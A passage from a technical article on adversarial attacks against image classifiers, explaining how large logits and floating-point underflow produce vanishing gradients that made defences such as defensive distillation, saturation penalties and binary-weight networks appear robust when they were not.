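| 16-bit | αm ≈ 7.6 | αm ≈ 9.7 | αm ≈ 17.3 |
| 32-bit | αm ≈ 16.6 | αm ≈ 87.3 | αm ≈ 104.0 |
| 64-bit | αm ≈ 36.7 | αm ≈ 708.4 | αm ≈ 745.1 |

In the worked example, α = 100 gives αm = 400 and a gradient of 4 × 10⁻¹⁷². This is far too small for 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds it to zero, so PGD doesn't move. 64-bit arithmetic represents it at full precision, and PGD takes the right step.

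These thresholds are approximate for a real network. If several classes tie for the second-largest logit, the top probability rounds to 1 only at a larger logit gap, by up to log 9 ≈ 2.2 with ten classes. Backpropagation also multiplies the error signal by the network's weights, and small products can underflow at a smaller gap.

### Checking the thresholds

Yu and colleagues give values of αm beyond which an exponential underflows: 16.6 for 16-bit, 103.3 for 32-bit and 744.4 for 64-bit numbers. These are the negative logarithms of the smallest subnormal number in each format. The table's values are larger by log 2, or 0.7, because a computer that rounds to the nearest number turns a result into zero only when it is below half of that smallest number. The 32-bit threshold for rounding to 1 is also 16.6, because 2⁻²⁴ happens to be both the smallest positive 16-bit number and half the step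 above 1 in 32-bit arithmetic.

For rounding, they assume an error of at most 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁻²³ or 2⁻⁵², the gap between 1 and the next number in each format. Using the full gap instead of half of it would lower the thresholds in the first column by 0.7. They then divide this fixed error by the size of the gradient to get a relative error. This is appropriate for p_y − 1, where the computer subtracts two nearly equal numbers, but it overestimates the error in the wrong classes' probabilities, which the computer calculates directly and whose rounding errors shrink with them. Their analysis therefore supports the thresholds but is imprecise about the range between them, where the gradient is incomplete but not yet zero.

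Mahmood and colleagues calculated the last step of backpropagation by hand for two similar-looking marks given to their ballot-reading networks. One had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8, and its gradient was exactly zero. The other had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a margin of 36.6, and its gradient was nonzero. Both results fit the limits of 32-bit arithmetic. A margin of 97.8 lies between 87.3 and 104.0, where the outcome depends on whether the system keeps subnormal numbers. The wrong class's probability would be a subnormal number of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, so the zero gradient suggests that the system discarded it. At a margin of 36.6, that probability is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic stores easily.

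They also ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 filled-in and 500 empty ballot bubbles. On a small convolutional network trained on clear-cut bubbles, the gradient at the first step was zero for all the filled-in bubbles and none of the empty ones. The empty ones had an average wrong-class probability of about 10⁻²¹, or a margin near 48. The network's confidence printed as 1.0 for both kinds, so you can't tell from a displayed confidence of 1.0 whether the gradient has underflowed.

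Mahmood and colleagues suspect that TensorFloat-32, a faster format that PyTorch uses for some operations, makes zero gradients more common. It keeps fewer digits than the standard 32-bit format but has the same number of exponent bits, so underflow should begin at nearly the same margin, though coarser rounding elsewhere in the network can alter the logits. The researchers also observed zero gradients with the standard 32-bit format, and did not test 64-bit numbers.

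### Attacks aimed at a chosen class

The vanishing gradient belongs to the loss that an untargeted attack raises, −log p_y. A targeted attack picks a wrong class t and lowers −log p_t instead. Replacing y with t in the derivation gives

∇CE(αz, t) = α Σ_{i≠t} p_i ∇(z_i − z_t)

When the classifier is confident in the correct class y, one of the weights in the sum is now p_y, which is close to 1. The gradient is therefore approximately α∇(z_y − z_t), which grows with α. Yu and colleagues likewise conclude that, before a targeted attack succeeds, the coefficient they track rises steadily with the scale.

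This escape works only if the program calculates the loss directly from the logits. If it first computes the probabilities and then takes the logarithm, p_t may already have become zero. The derivative of p_t with respect to every logit contains p_t as a factor, so it is zero too, and taking the logarithm afterwards cannot recover the lost information.

That would explain what Carlini and Wagner (2016) observed with targeted attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The networks they examined had logits that were on average roughly 100 times larger than usual. In most cases, the wrong classes' probabilities and the gradients rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. An attack based on L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method, then made no progress and stopped. FGSM at first failed for the same reason.

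### Why attacks that use the gradient's size fail sooner

An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient can continue until the gradient is exactly zero, but if its steps are proportional to the gradient, they become too small to be useful much earlier. Gupta and Ajanthan describe the ℓ2 version of PGD as this second kind of attack, which adds a fixed multiple of the raw gradient to the image at each step.

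In the worked example, with a multiplier of 0.1, such an attack needs about 150 steps to reach the boundary when α = 1. When α = 5, its first step is only 2 × 10⁻⁹ long. The steps lengthen as the margin falls, but the attack would still need almost 50 million of them in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it may not change the image at all, even though the gradient is nonzero and points the right way. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so adding 2 × 10⁻⁹ to a pixel value in this range returns the same value.

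Dividing the gradient by its length, as other ℓ2 implementations do, removes most of this problem but adds new ones. Programs usually calculate the length by squaring the entries, and the square of e^{−αm} is e^{−2αm}. Unless the program rescales the entries first, the squares can underflow in 32-bit arithmetic from αm ≈ 52, half the usual threshold, making the computed length zero even though the gradient isn't. A program may also add a small constant to the length to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 10⁻¹², the gradient of 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ at α = 10 produces a step less than a ten-thousandth as long as intended.

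The size of a gradient also matters when an attack adds several gradients before taking the sign. Matyasko and colleagues study this in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel of an image. The attacker wants to change as many of these labels as possible and usually raises the average cross-entropy over all pixels. A correctly labelled pixel with αm = 20 has an error signal of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, while a pixel that the network already gets badly wrong has one close to 1. The wrong pixel therefore dominates the sum and determines its signs. Matyasko and colleagues find that PGD has difficulty changing high-confidence pixels and instead keeps raising the loss on pixels whose labels it has already changed. The sign step doesn't prevent this, even in exact arithmetic, because it comes after the addition.

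### Why more steps and restarts rarely help

Once the whole gradient is zero, PGD stays at the same point no matter how many steps it takes. A larger step size doesn't help, because it multiplies zero.

Croce and Hein report a clear case in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, which is 81.3% accurate on unaltered images. They ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss with 100 steps and five restarts, using three step sizes from ε/10 to 2ε, each with and without momentum. All six versions gave a robust accuracy of 78.94%. When the same attacks used the margin as the loss, robust accuracy fell to between 40% and 42%. Separately, they found that almost every entry of the unscaled network's gradient was zero, and that dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

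Step size also made no difference on another network until the attack had a gradient to follow. Croce and Hein attacked a ResNet-110 (a 110-layer image classifier) and measured a robust accuracy of 90.2% whether the steps were ε/10 or ε/2. After they divided the logits by a million, robust accuracy fell to 12.9% with steps of ε/10 and 2.5% with steps of ε/2.

Random restarts have a better chance because they begin at different points, some of which may have a smaller margin. But random noise changes the margin far less than a deliberate perturbation of the same maximum size. Consider a linear model with d pixel values and weights of equal size w. A deliberate perturbation can lower the margin by εwd, because every pixel change lowers it. Uniform noise between −ε and ε partly cancels out and typically shifts the margin by only εw√(d/3). The deliberate perturbation's effect is √(3d) times larger,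 which is 96 times for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values.

Suppose αm is 400 and a perturbation using the full ε is just enough to cross the boundary. A random start typically changes αm by about 4, but it would have to lower αm by almost 300, to about 104, to produce a nonzero 32-bit gradient. Now suppose αm is 110 and the best perturbation could lower it by 1,100. A random start then typically changes αm by about 11, and almost a third of random starts bring it below 104. One such start can be enough, because each successful step lowers the margin and increases the gradient, and the attack continues to the boundary. Restarts therefore help only with images that lie just inside the flat region.

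Gupta and Ajanthan's results fit this pattern. They attacked networks with binary weights (+1 or −1) on CIFAR-10, using 20 steps and ε = 8/255. Increasing the number of random starts from one to 20 lowered one network's robust accuracy from 27% to 18% and another's from 47% to 38%. Ordinary networks with the same two architectures had 0% robust accuracy under 20 restarts. Adding more steps did not improve the attack.

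Mahmood and colleagues also advise against relying on a random start when attacking their ballot networks. Zero gradients were so common in these networks that an attack could reach one after its first step, and a random start doesn't guarantee that the attack will avoid them.

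## Did defensive distillation protect networks or only hide their gradients?

Defensive distillation is a training method that leaves a network with very large logits. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed it to protect against adversarial examples and reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. Within a year, other researchers showed that nearly all of this improvement came from vanishing gradients. The adversarial examples still existed and were only somewhat further from the original images than before.

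### The procedure

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large "teacher" network labels the training images with its probabilities, and a smaller network learns from these labels. Papernot and colleagues wanted robustness instead of compression, so they gave both networks the same size and structure. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels, dividing its logits by a high temperature T before the softmax.
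2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels.
3. Train the second network on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

The ordinary label for a handwritten 7 gives the class "7" a probability of 1. If the 7 is badly written, its soft label might give 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1". Papernot and colleagues argued that training on ordinary labels makes a network overconfident, while training on soft labels lets it learn which classes resemble each other. They expected this to help the network classify images unlike those in its training set, including adversarial ones.

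Training at a high temperature makes the logits larger, because the loss depends only on the logits divided by T. Suppose an ordinary network gives the cat photograph the logits 3, 1 and 0. A network trained at T = 100 needs logits of 300, 100 and 0 to produce the same probabilities. The distilled network needs equally large logits, because it has to match the teacher's probabilities at the same temperature. Step 4 then removes the division by T, so the softmax receives 300, 100 and 0. The probability of "dog" falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

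Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this growth on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The logits' average L1 norm (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100, an 83-fold increase. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found logits roughly 15 times larger at T = 30. One likely reason the growth falls short of T is that dividing the logits by T also divides the training gradient with respect to them by T, so they grow more slowly and training may end before they reach their full size.

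### The 2015 results

Papernot and colleagues tested their networks with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. It repeatedly picks the pixels that most favour the chosen wrong class. The researchers let it change at most 112 values, or 14.3% of an MNIST image. They took 100 images from each dataset and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network.

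| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed the accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature, so the protection appeared to cost almost nothing.

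The row for T = 1 is a useful control because those networks learned from soft labels but their temperature never changed. The attack did slightly worse on MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-10. Soft labels alone therefore gave little or no protection, and the large effect appeared only when the temperature was higher in training than at test time. Katzir and Elovici later dropped the teacher and the soft labels, trained a single network at a high temperature and then set T to 1. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, this network matched full defensive distillation in accuracy and in resistance to attack.

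Defensive distillation made the gradients much smaller. The average size of the gradient's entries was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 of them with distillation at T = 100. Papernot and colleagues computed these gradients in 32-bit arithmetic, so many of them had probably rounded to zero. The researchers reported reductions by factors of more than 10³⁰ and took this as a sign that the network had become smoother around each image.

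Another of the paper's measurements suggests a different explanation, that the network's logits were enlarged. At T = 20, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 81.06%, with every misclassified image counted as zero. Its accuracy was 81.39%, so its average confidence on the images it got right was about 99.6%. Enlarged logits would be expected to produce such high confidence.

Papernot and colleagues also estimated how many pixels an attacker has to change. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 14.08%. But this estimate also came from JSMA, and 14.08% is close to the 14.3% limit at which the attack stopped in the earlier test. If the same limit applied here, the average mostly reflects failed searches and is a poor measure of the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

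### Where the smoothness argument fails

The paper supports its interpretation with a formula for how fast the probability of class i changes with a pixel x_j:

∂p_i/∂x_j = (1/T) · p_i · Σ_l p_l (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_l/∂x_j)

Papernot and colleagues conclude that raising the softmax temperature T "for fixed values of the logits" shrinks the derivatives of the output probabilities with respect to the input, both because of the factor 1/T and because the softmax divides the logits by T. This is correct if someone raises the temperature of a network that is already trained. But defensive distillation trains the network at a high temperature, so the logits grow to compensate for the division. The temperature is then set back to 1 when the network is used, which removes the factor 1/T.

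The paper offers the "intuition" that returning to T = 1 leaves the network's sensitivity unchanged, because the weights and the ranking of the classes stay the same, but adds that "further formal analysis is needed". This reasoning fails because the weights determine how the logits respond to a pixel, but the sensitivity of the probabilities also depends on the temperature.

A two-class example shows the size of the error. Suppose an ordinary network has a margin of 2 at some image, and the margin falls by 1 for each unit of movement towards the decision boundary. Suppose training at T = 100 makes the logits exactly 100 times larger. The slope in the table is how fast the correct class's probability falls.

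| Network | Margin | T | Slope at the image | Slope at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary logits at high T, as in the 2015 analysis | 2 | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Distilled, during training | 200 | 100 | 0.105 | 0.25 |
| Distilled, in use | 200 | 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 25 |

The 2015 analysis describes the second row, where the slope is small everywhere. During training, the distilled network is in the third row and is exactly as sensitive as the ordinary network. In use, its slope is almost zero at the image but 100 times the ordinary network's at the boundary. The boundary is 2 units from the image in every row. Papernot and colleagues' measurements of tiny gradients were therefore consistent with a network that had become less smooth overall and no more robust.

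### Two versions of JSMA and two reasons for failure

Both versions of JSMA failed against distilled networks. The original version uses the logits. Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner in private correspondence that they had attacked distilled networks with a version that uses the softmax probabilities. The gradients vanish in this version for the reasons given in the previous section, which explains the published success rate of 0.45%.

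The logit version has no vanishing gradient because it never passes through the softmax. Its weakness is how it chooses pixels. For each pair of pixels, it calculates A, the effect on the target class's logit, and B, the combined effect on all the other logits. Among pairs with a positive A and a negative B, it picks the one with the largest A × (−B).

But B gives every class other than the target the same weight, however unlikely the class is. The cat photograph has logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox. Suppose the target is "dog", and changing two pixels would lower the cat logit by 1, raise the dog logit by 1.5 and raise the fox logit by 1.2. The new logits would be 2, 2.5 and 1.2, so the attack would have succeeded. But it rejects this pair of pixels because the cat and fox logits together rise by 0.2, which makes B positive.

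Larger logits can't fully explain the failure on distilled networks, although Carlini and Wagner attribute it to larger logits magnifying this flaw. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies A and B by 100 for every pair, which changes neither their signs nor the ranking of the pairs. The logit version of JSMA would therefore choose the same pixels in the same order and succeed on the same images. If it does much worse on a distilled network, that network must differ from an ordinary one in more than scale. For example, the logits of very unlikely classes might respond more strongly to pixel changes, relative to the other logits. Carlini and Wagner did not test this, so the cause of the second failure is still partly unknown.

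### Dividing by the temperature

The repair in Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper deals with both problems. Their attack divides the distilled network's logits by T and then applies the softmax:

p̂ = softmax(z/T)

Dividing the logits returns them to the scale used in training, so the gradients no longer vanish. When the attack chooses pixels using probabilities instead of logits, an unlikely class such as "fox" has little influence on the choice.

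They also replaced the product A × (−B) with the difference A − B and searched over single pixels instead of pairs. Since the probabilities add up to 1, whatever the target class gains, the other classes lose, so B equals −A. The new rule therefore picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, this attack reached the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. It also worked at the other temperatures between 1 and 100. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had adjusted the attack to work well on distilled networks, so it doesn't show that distillation makes a network weaker. But the distilled network still had adversarial examples for almost every image,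 well within the 112-pixel limit under which JSMA had failed to find them.

The success of such a small change also counts against the 2015 paper's claim that defensive distillation "does not start an arms race". Papernot and colleagues reasoned that existing attacks were already close to optimal for any network, so an attacker who knew about the defence would have no obvious way to adapt. Carlini and Wagner point out that JSMA was never optimal. They recommend finding out why an attack fails against a new defence, since the reason may be superficial.

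### How much robustness was left?

In their longer follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner tested distilled networks against three new optimisation attacks, each using a different distance measure. These attacks work directly on the gaps between logits and so avoid the softmax. All three succeeded on 100% of the images from both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the average size of the change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class. The first measure counts changed pixels, and the other two are the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances for pixel values between 0 and 1.

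| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added "almost no value". This fits the MNIST figures better than the CIFAR-10 ones, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances grew by roughly 80%. But even after that increase, the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ distance is only about 6 of a pixel's 255 brightness steps, and no increase in the table is close to the ninefold improvement that the 2015 paper reported for MNIST.

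They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked them with both JSMA and the new attack. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, just as in 2015. The average ℓ2 distance that the new attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). This is the most direct evidence against the original claim, because temperature was supposed to control robustness, yet it changed JSMA's success rate without changing how far away the adversarial examples were. It also suggests that the modest differences in the table come from something else, such as the soft labels or ordinary variation between training runs.

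A transfer experiment also suggests that distillation made a small real difference. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and required the wrong class to lead by a logit gap of κ. Nearly all of them fooled another ordinary network at κ = 20, but it took κ = 40 before all of them fooled a distilled one. Transfer depends only on the target network's decisions, so the size of the distilled network's logits can't explain the difference. Its decision boundaries must have been somewhat harder to cross from the attacker's starting points, but an attacker could still cross them without ever seeing the distilled network's gradients.

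### Unaltered images and targeted attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used FGSM to attack networks distilled at T = 50. On MNIST and on notMNIST, a set of letters, most of the resulting images were identical to the originals because the gradient had underflowed to zero. When Ross and Doshi-Velez used images altered to fool other networks, the apparent robustness disappeared, and the distilled networks generally did no better than undefended ones and often did worse.

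Averaging the gradient's size across images can hide the problem. In their measurements, the gradient vanished for most images, but its average size was larger for the distilled network than for any other network compared, because a minority of images had enormous gradients. The gradient formula predicts this for images that a network already misclassifies.

The gradient did not vanish for targeted FGSM, and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable to it as undistilled ones. Katzir and Elovici found the same with a network trained to tell just two MNIST digits apart and distilled at T = 30. Ordinary FGSM mostly failed, while targeted FGSM succeeded. Both attacks had the same goal, because the only wrong answer was the other digit. The targeted attack therefore found the kind of adversarial examples that the ordinary attack had missed.

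Katzir and Elovici conclude that defensive distillation is "highly effective" against untargeted attacks and unsuitable against targeted ones. The first claim is too generous, because the defence only stops a particular calculation. An attacker who would accept any wrong class can instead run a targeted attack on each class in turn, or divide the logits by T.

They also try to explain why JSMA fails even though it is targeted, saying that the part of the attack that lowers the correct class's probability has no gradient. But the part that raises the target's probability has no gradient either, because it uses the probability itself, while targeted FGSM uses its logarithm.

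### The replies from Papernot and McDaniel

Papernot and McDaniel published new results in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* in July 2016, the same month as Carlini and Wagner's first paper. They attacked MNIST networks with FGSM at ε = 0.3, using all 10,000 test images. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time on an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time on a network distilled at T = 100. They conceded nothing and did not mention Carlini and Wagner's attack. Vanishing gradients would also produce this result, as Ross and Doshi-Velez later showed with images that their attack left unaltered.

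Carlini and Wagner state that FGSM still fails against distilled networks after the attacker divides the logits by T, and they say that they cannot explain why. They cite the July report for this result, but the report doesn't describe such a test. The result carries limited weight because the FGSM they describe is targeted and takes only one step. In their tests on ordinary networks, it reached a random target for just 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images.

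The position had shifted by November 2016, when *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a survey that Papernot and McDaniel co-wrote, discussed defensive distillation under the heading of gradient masking. The survey mentioned Carlini and Wagner's work only briefly, as an attack that distillation fails to stop "on one dataset". But it accepted the more general point that an attacker with a substitute network can evade any defence that hides gradients without correcting the network's mistakes.

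Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, made the concession explicit. They acknowledge that attackers can evade the original method, that it destroys the gradients which attacks need "instead of reducing the model's error", and that it suffers from "numerical instabilities". Their revised method keeps T = 1 for both networks, which removes the source of the enlarged logits. It works as follows:

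1. Train the first network on the ordinary labels.
2. Run it about 20 times on each training image, randomly switching off some of its neurons each time, and measure how much the logits vary. A large variation means the network is uncertain about the image.
3. Give each image a new label that divides the probability between its correct class and an extra "outlier" class. The more uncertain the first network was, the more the outlier class receives, up to a maximum of 0.9.
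4. Train the second network on these labels, with an added term in the loss that depends on the gap between the correct logit and its highest rival.

An image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. The defence counts as successful if the network either classifies an adversarial image correctly or labels it an outlier.

Papernot and McDaniel's new network classified 97.28% of unaltered MNIST images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. It handled a large share of FGSM-type and JSMA images correctly when the ℓ2 size of the change was below 4, but an optimisation attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded at some settings. Papernot and McDaniel also built adversarial images on substitute networks, both with and without the defence. These images worked about as well as direct attacks, which is some evidence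 against gradient masking. They call the evaluation preliminary, and it covers only MNIST.

The revised method can't support the original claim because it drops the temperature change that produced the 2015 results. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes the fall from 95% to under 0.5% as a "remarkable improvement" and attributes it to the 10³⁰-fold reduction in gradients. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead cites Carlini's work as evidence that defensive distillation is insufficient alone. It recommends adding adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, and methods for detecting them. The other methods could make this combination robust, but the enlarged logits would make that robustness harder to measure.

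## How do logits become too large when nobody intends it?

Defensive distillation enlarges a network's logits because the temperature changes between training and use. Other networks have ended up with overly large logits without a temperature change. Their designers wanted neurons that behave more like biological ones, weights that need less memory, or just a classifier for an easy task. The large logits were a side effect, and they made the networks look more robust to gradient attacks than they were.

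### A penalty that saturates neurons

An activation function turns the weighted sum h of a neuron's inputs into the neuron's output. The sigmoid, σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^{−h}), is almost flat when h is far from zero. The ReLU returns h when h is positive and zero otherwise, so it is completely flat for negative h. A neuron is saturated when h is in a flat part of the function, where a small change in h hardly changes the output.

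Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, deliberately trained networks to saturate. Their idea came from neuroscience. The branches of a biological neuron contain switch-like mechanisms that stop more than about 10 to 100 inputs from adding up linearly, whereas adversarial examples exploit sums over many inputs. Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty to the training loss:

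λ Σ_l Σ_i φ(h_i^l)

Here h_i^l is the summed input to neuron i in layer l, and λ is the strength of the penalty, which they raised gradually during training. The function φ measures how far a neuron is from saturation. It is max(0, h) for ReLU networks and the slope σ(h)(1 − σ(h)) for sigmoid networks.

The penalty worked best against FGSM when it covered every layer, including the last one, whose sums are the logits. There, the sigmoid version directly enlarges the logits, because training can reduce the penalty by pushing every logit away from zero. The penalty is 0.25 for a logit of 0, 0.007 for a logit of 5 or −5, and 0.00005 for a logit of 10 or −10. The ReLU version discourages positive logits but doesn't limit how negative the wrong classes' logits become.

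On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the penalty appeared to work well. A convolutional network's accuracy under FGSM rose from 5.62% to 98.45%, compared with 83.83% for adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed.

Nayebi and Ganguli attributed this to flatness, because an image could move far in pixel space while the output probabilities barely changed. But large logits produce the same flatness without moving the decision boundary, and the 2015 argument for defensive distillation had the same weakness. At one point Nayebi and Ganguli treat the "irrelevant global scaling" of the logits as having no effect on the probabilities, but scaling does change the probabilities and leaves only the decision unchanged.

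Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, showed how the gradients failed. They didn't have the original code, so they trained their own three-layer networks with the same penalty. The table gives the accuracy of these networks.

| Network | Unaltered images | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with stabilised gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
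| Sigmoid, no penalty | 98% | 2.5% | not tested |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, no penalty | 98.7% | 0.2% | not tested |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in the ordinary network. The whole gradient was zero for 97.9% of the images, so FGSM returned those images unchanged.

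In a sigmoid network, the hidden layers can make the gradient zero, just as the softmax can. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each neuron's slope, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)). At h = 40, 32-bit arithmetic rounds σ(h) to 1, so the computed slope is 0. If this happens to every neuron in a layer, no gradient reaches the image.

Brendel and Bethge calculated the gradient on a copy of the network with a lower gain, the number that multiplies h before the sigmoid. With a gain of 0.1, h = 40 becomes 4, so the neuron's output is 0.982 instead of 1, and σ(1 − σ) is 0.018 instead of 0. In their experiments, FGSM was highly successful once the gain was below 0.001. They then tested the resulting images on the original network, which is essential because changing the gain of hidden neurons, unlike dividing the logits, can change the network's decisions.

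In the ReLU network, the saturation occurred in the softmax. When Brendel and Bethge scaled down the network's logits, its accuracy under FGSM fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

They acknowledged that the same attack might not work on the original networks. They also didn't test the resistance to iterative targeted attacks that Nayebi and Ganguli had reported. But they showed that networks trained with this penalty could pass the FGSM test despite having almost no robustness, so the FGSM results could no longer support the original claim.

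### Binary weights

In a binary network, every weight is +1 or −1, so each takes one bit of memory instead of 32. Some binary networks restrict the neurons' outputs in the same way. Weights of ±1 are much larger than usual, and so are the sums they produce. If a neuron adds up 1,024 inputs of +1 or −1 and the weights have random signs, the sum is typically about 32 in magnitude with weights of ±1, but only 1.6 with weights of ±0.05.

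Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, found that one binary network for MNIST had logits about four times larger than a full-precision network's. They compared the effect to defensive distillation. To correct it, they multiplied the outputs of the hidden layers by a small learned factor. The next table gives the accuracy of their largest networks against FGSM on the network itself and against FGSM images transferred from a substitute network, both with ε = 0.3.

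| Network | Direct FGSM | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 78% | 39% |
| Binary with learned factor | 16% | 54% |

Without the factor, the binary network resisted direct FGSM far better than the others. But images made on a substitute fooled it much more often than images made with its own gradients, which is a strong sign of gradient masking. With the factor, the direct attack was again stronger, as expected. The factor also reduced the error rate on unaltered images from 2.3% to 1.2%. But training with the factor produced a different network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of logit size.

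A fourfold increase in the logits is also too small to make most gradients underflow. It would turn a margin of 10 into 40, well below the 32-bit underflow threshold of about 87. But at margins above 16.6, including 40, the computed gradient loses the term for the correct class and can point the wrong way.

Galloway and colleagues suspected a second kind of masking, which rescaling can't fix. Rounding a neuron's output to +1 or −1 makes the network respond in jumps, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to how the network responds nearby. They trained a tiny network with one binary hidden layer to compute the logical AND of two inputs. It learned a reasonable decision boundary, but its slopes had sharp edges and peaks. When they doubled the number of hidden neurons, the slopes almost disappeared.

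This might explain why their largest binary network classified 22% of the images correctly after 100 steps of a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the logits and avoids the softmax. The best full-precision network classified 1.8% correctly. Another version, which drew some of its weights at random on every pass, reached 71%, but this fell to 38% after 1,000 steps. Galloway and colleagues counted the randomness as a benefit, but it is also a known cause of gradient masking.

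### Choosing a scale factor for binary networks

Gupta and Ajanthan rescaled the logits of trained binary networks by a factor α only for the attack, without changing the networks themselves. Since the gradient shrinks when α is too large or too small, they proposed two rules for choosing a value in between.

The Jacobian rule starts with α equal to 1 divided by the average singular value of the network's Jacobian. Singular values measure how much the network stretches small changes to the image in different directions. With an average of 1, the error signal travels back to the image at roughly its own size. If the classifier is still too confident, the rule lowers α until the wrong classes share a probability of at least ρ, which Gupta and Ajanthan set to 0.01. The following condition guarantees this:

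α < log((K − 1)(1 − ρ)/ρ) / γ

K is the number of classes and γ is the gap between the largest and smallest logits. Suppose a network gives the cat photograph logits of 300, 100 and 0. Then γ = 300, and α must be below 5.29/300, or about 0.0176. At that value the logits become roughly 5.3, 1.8 and 0, and the probability of "cat" is 0.967. The limit is conservative because it is calculated as if every wrong class had the smallest logit.

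The Hessian rule is based on how quickly the gradient changes when the pixels change. The Hessian is the table of the loss's second derivatives, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For each image, the rule is to try a range of factors α and use the one that gives the largest norm. Gupta and Ajanthan reasoned that if a tiny change in the image noticeably changes the gradient, signals must be passing through the network in both directions. The norm is zero at α = 0 and approaches zero again when α is very large, so the best value lies in between.

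For a two-class model with linear logits, the Hessian norm is proportional to α²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. It peaks at αm ≈ 2.40, where m is the margin and the classifier is 92% confident. In the earlier example with a margin of 4, the rule would therefore give α = 0.6. The gradient is largest at αm ≈ 1.28, so the Hessian rule leaves the logits somewhat larger than a rule that maximised the gradient would.

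On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD left five architectures with binary weights at robust accuracies between 9% and 47%. Each rule reduced all five to 0% with the same number of steps and a single random start. A VGG-16 network with binary weights and binary outputs fell from 78.01% to 0.01% under the Jacobian rule and 0.02% under the Hessian rule. On CIFAR-100, with ε = 4/255, robust accuracies of up to 26% fell below 3%.

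The VGG-16 result also suggests that the jumpy gradients Galloway and colleagues worried about need not stop an attack. Once the logits were scaled correctly, PGD found nearly every adversarial example despite the binary outputs.

Designers of binary networks for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, usually keep the first and last layers in full precision and add scale factors throughout the network. Gupta and Ajanthan found no gradient masking in these networks, and ordinary PGD succeeded completely. Binary weights therefore don't have to hide gradients if the design controls the scale.

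### A training loss without a softmax

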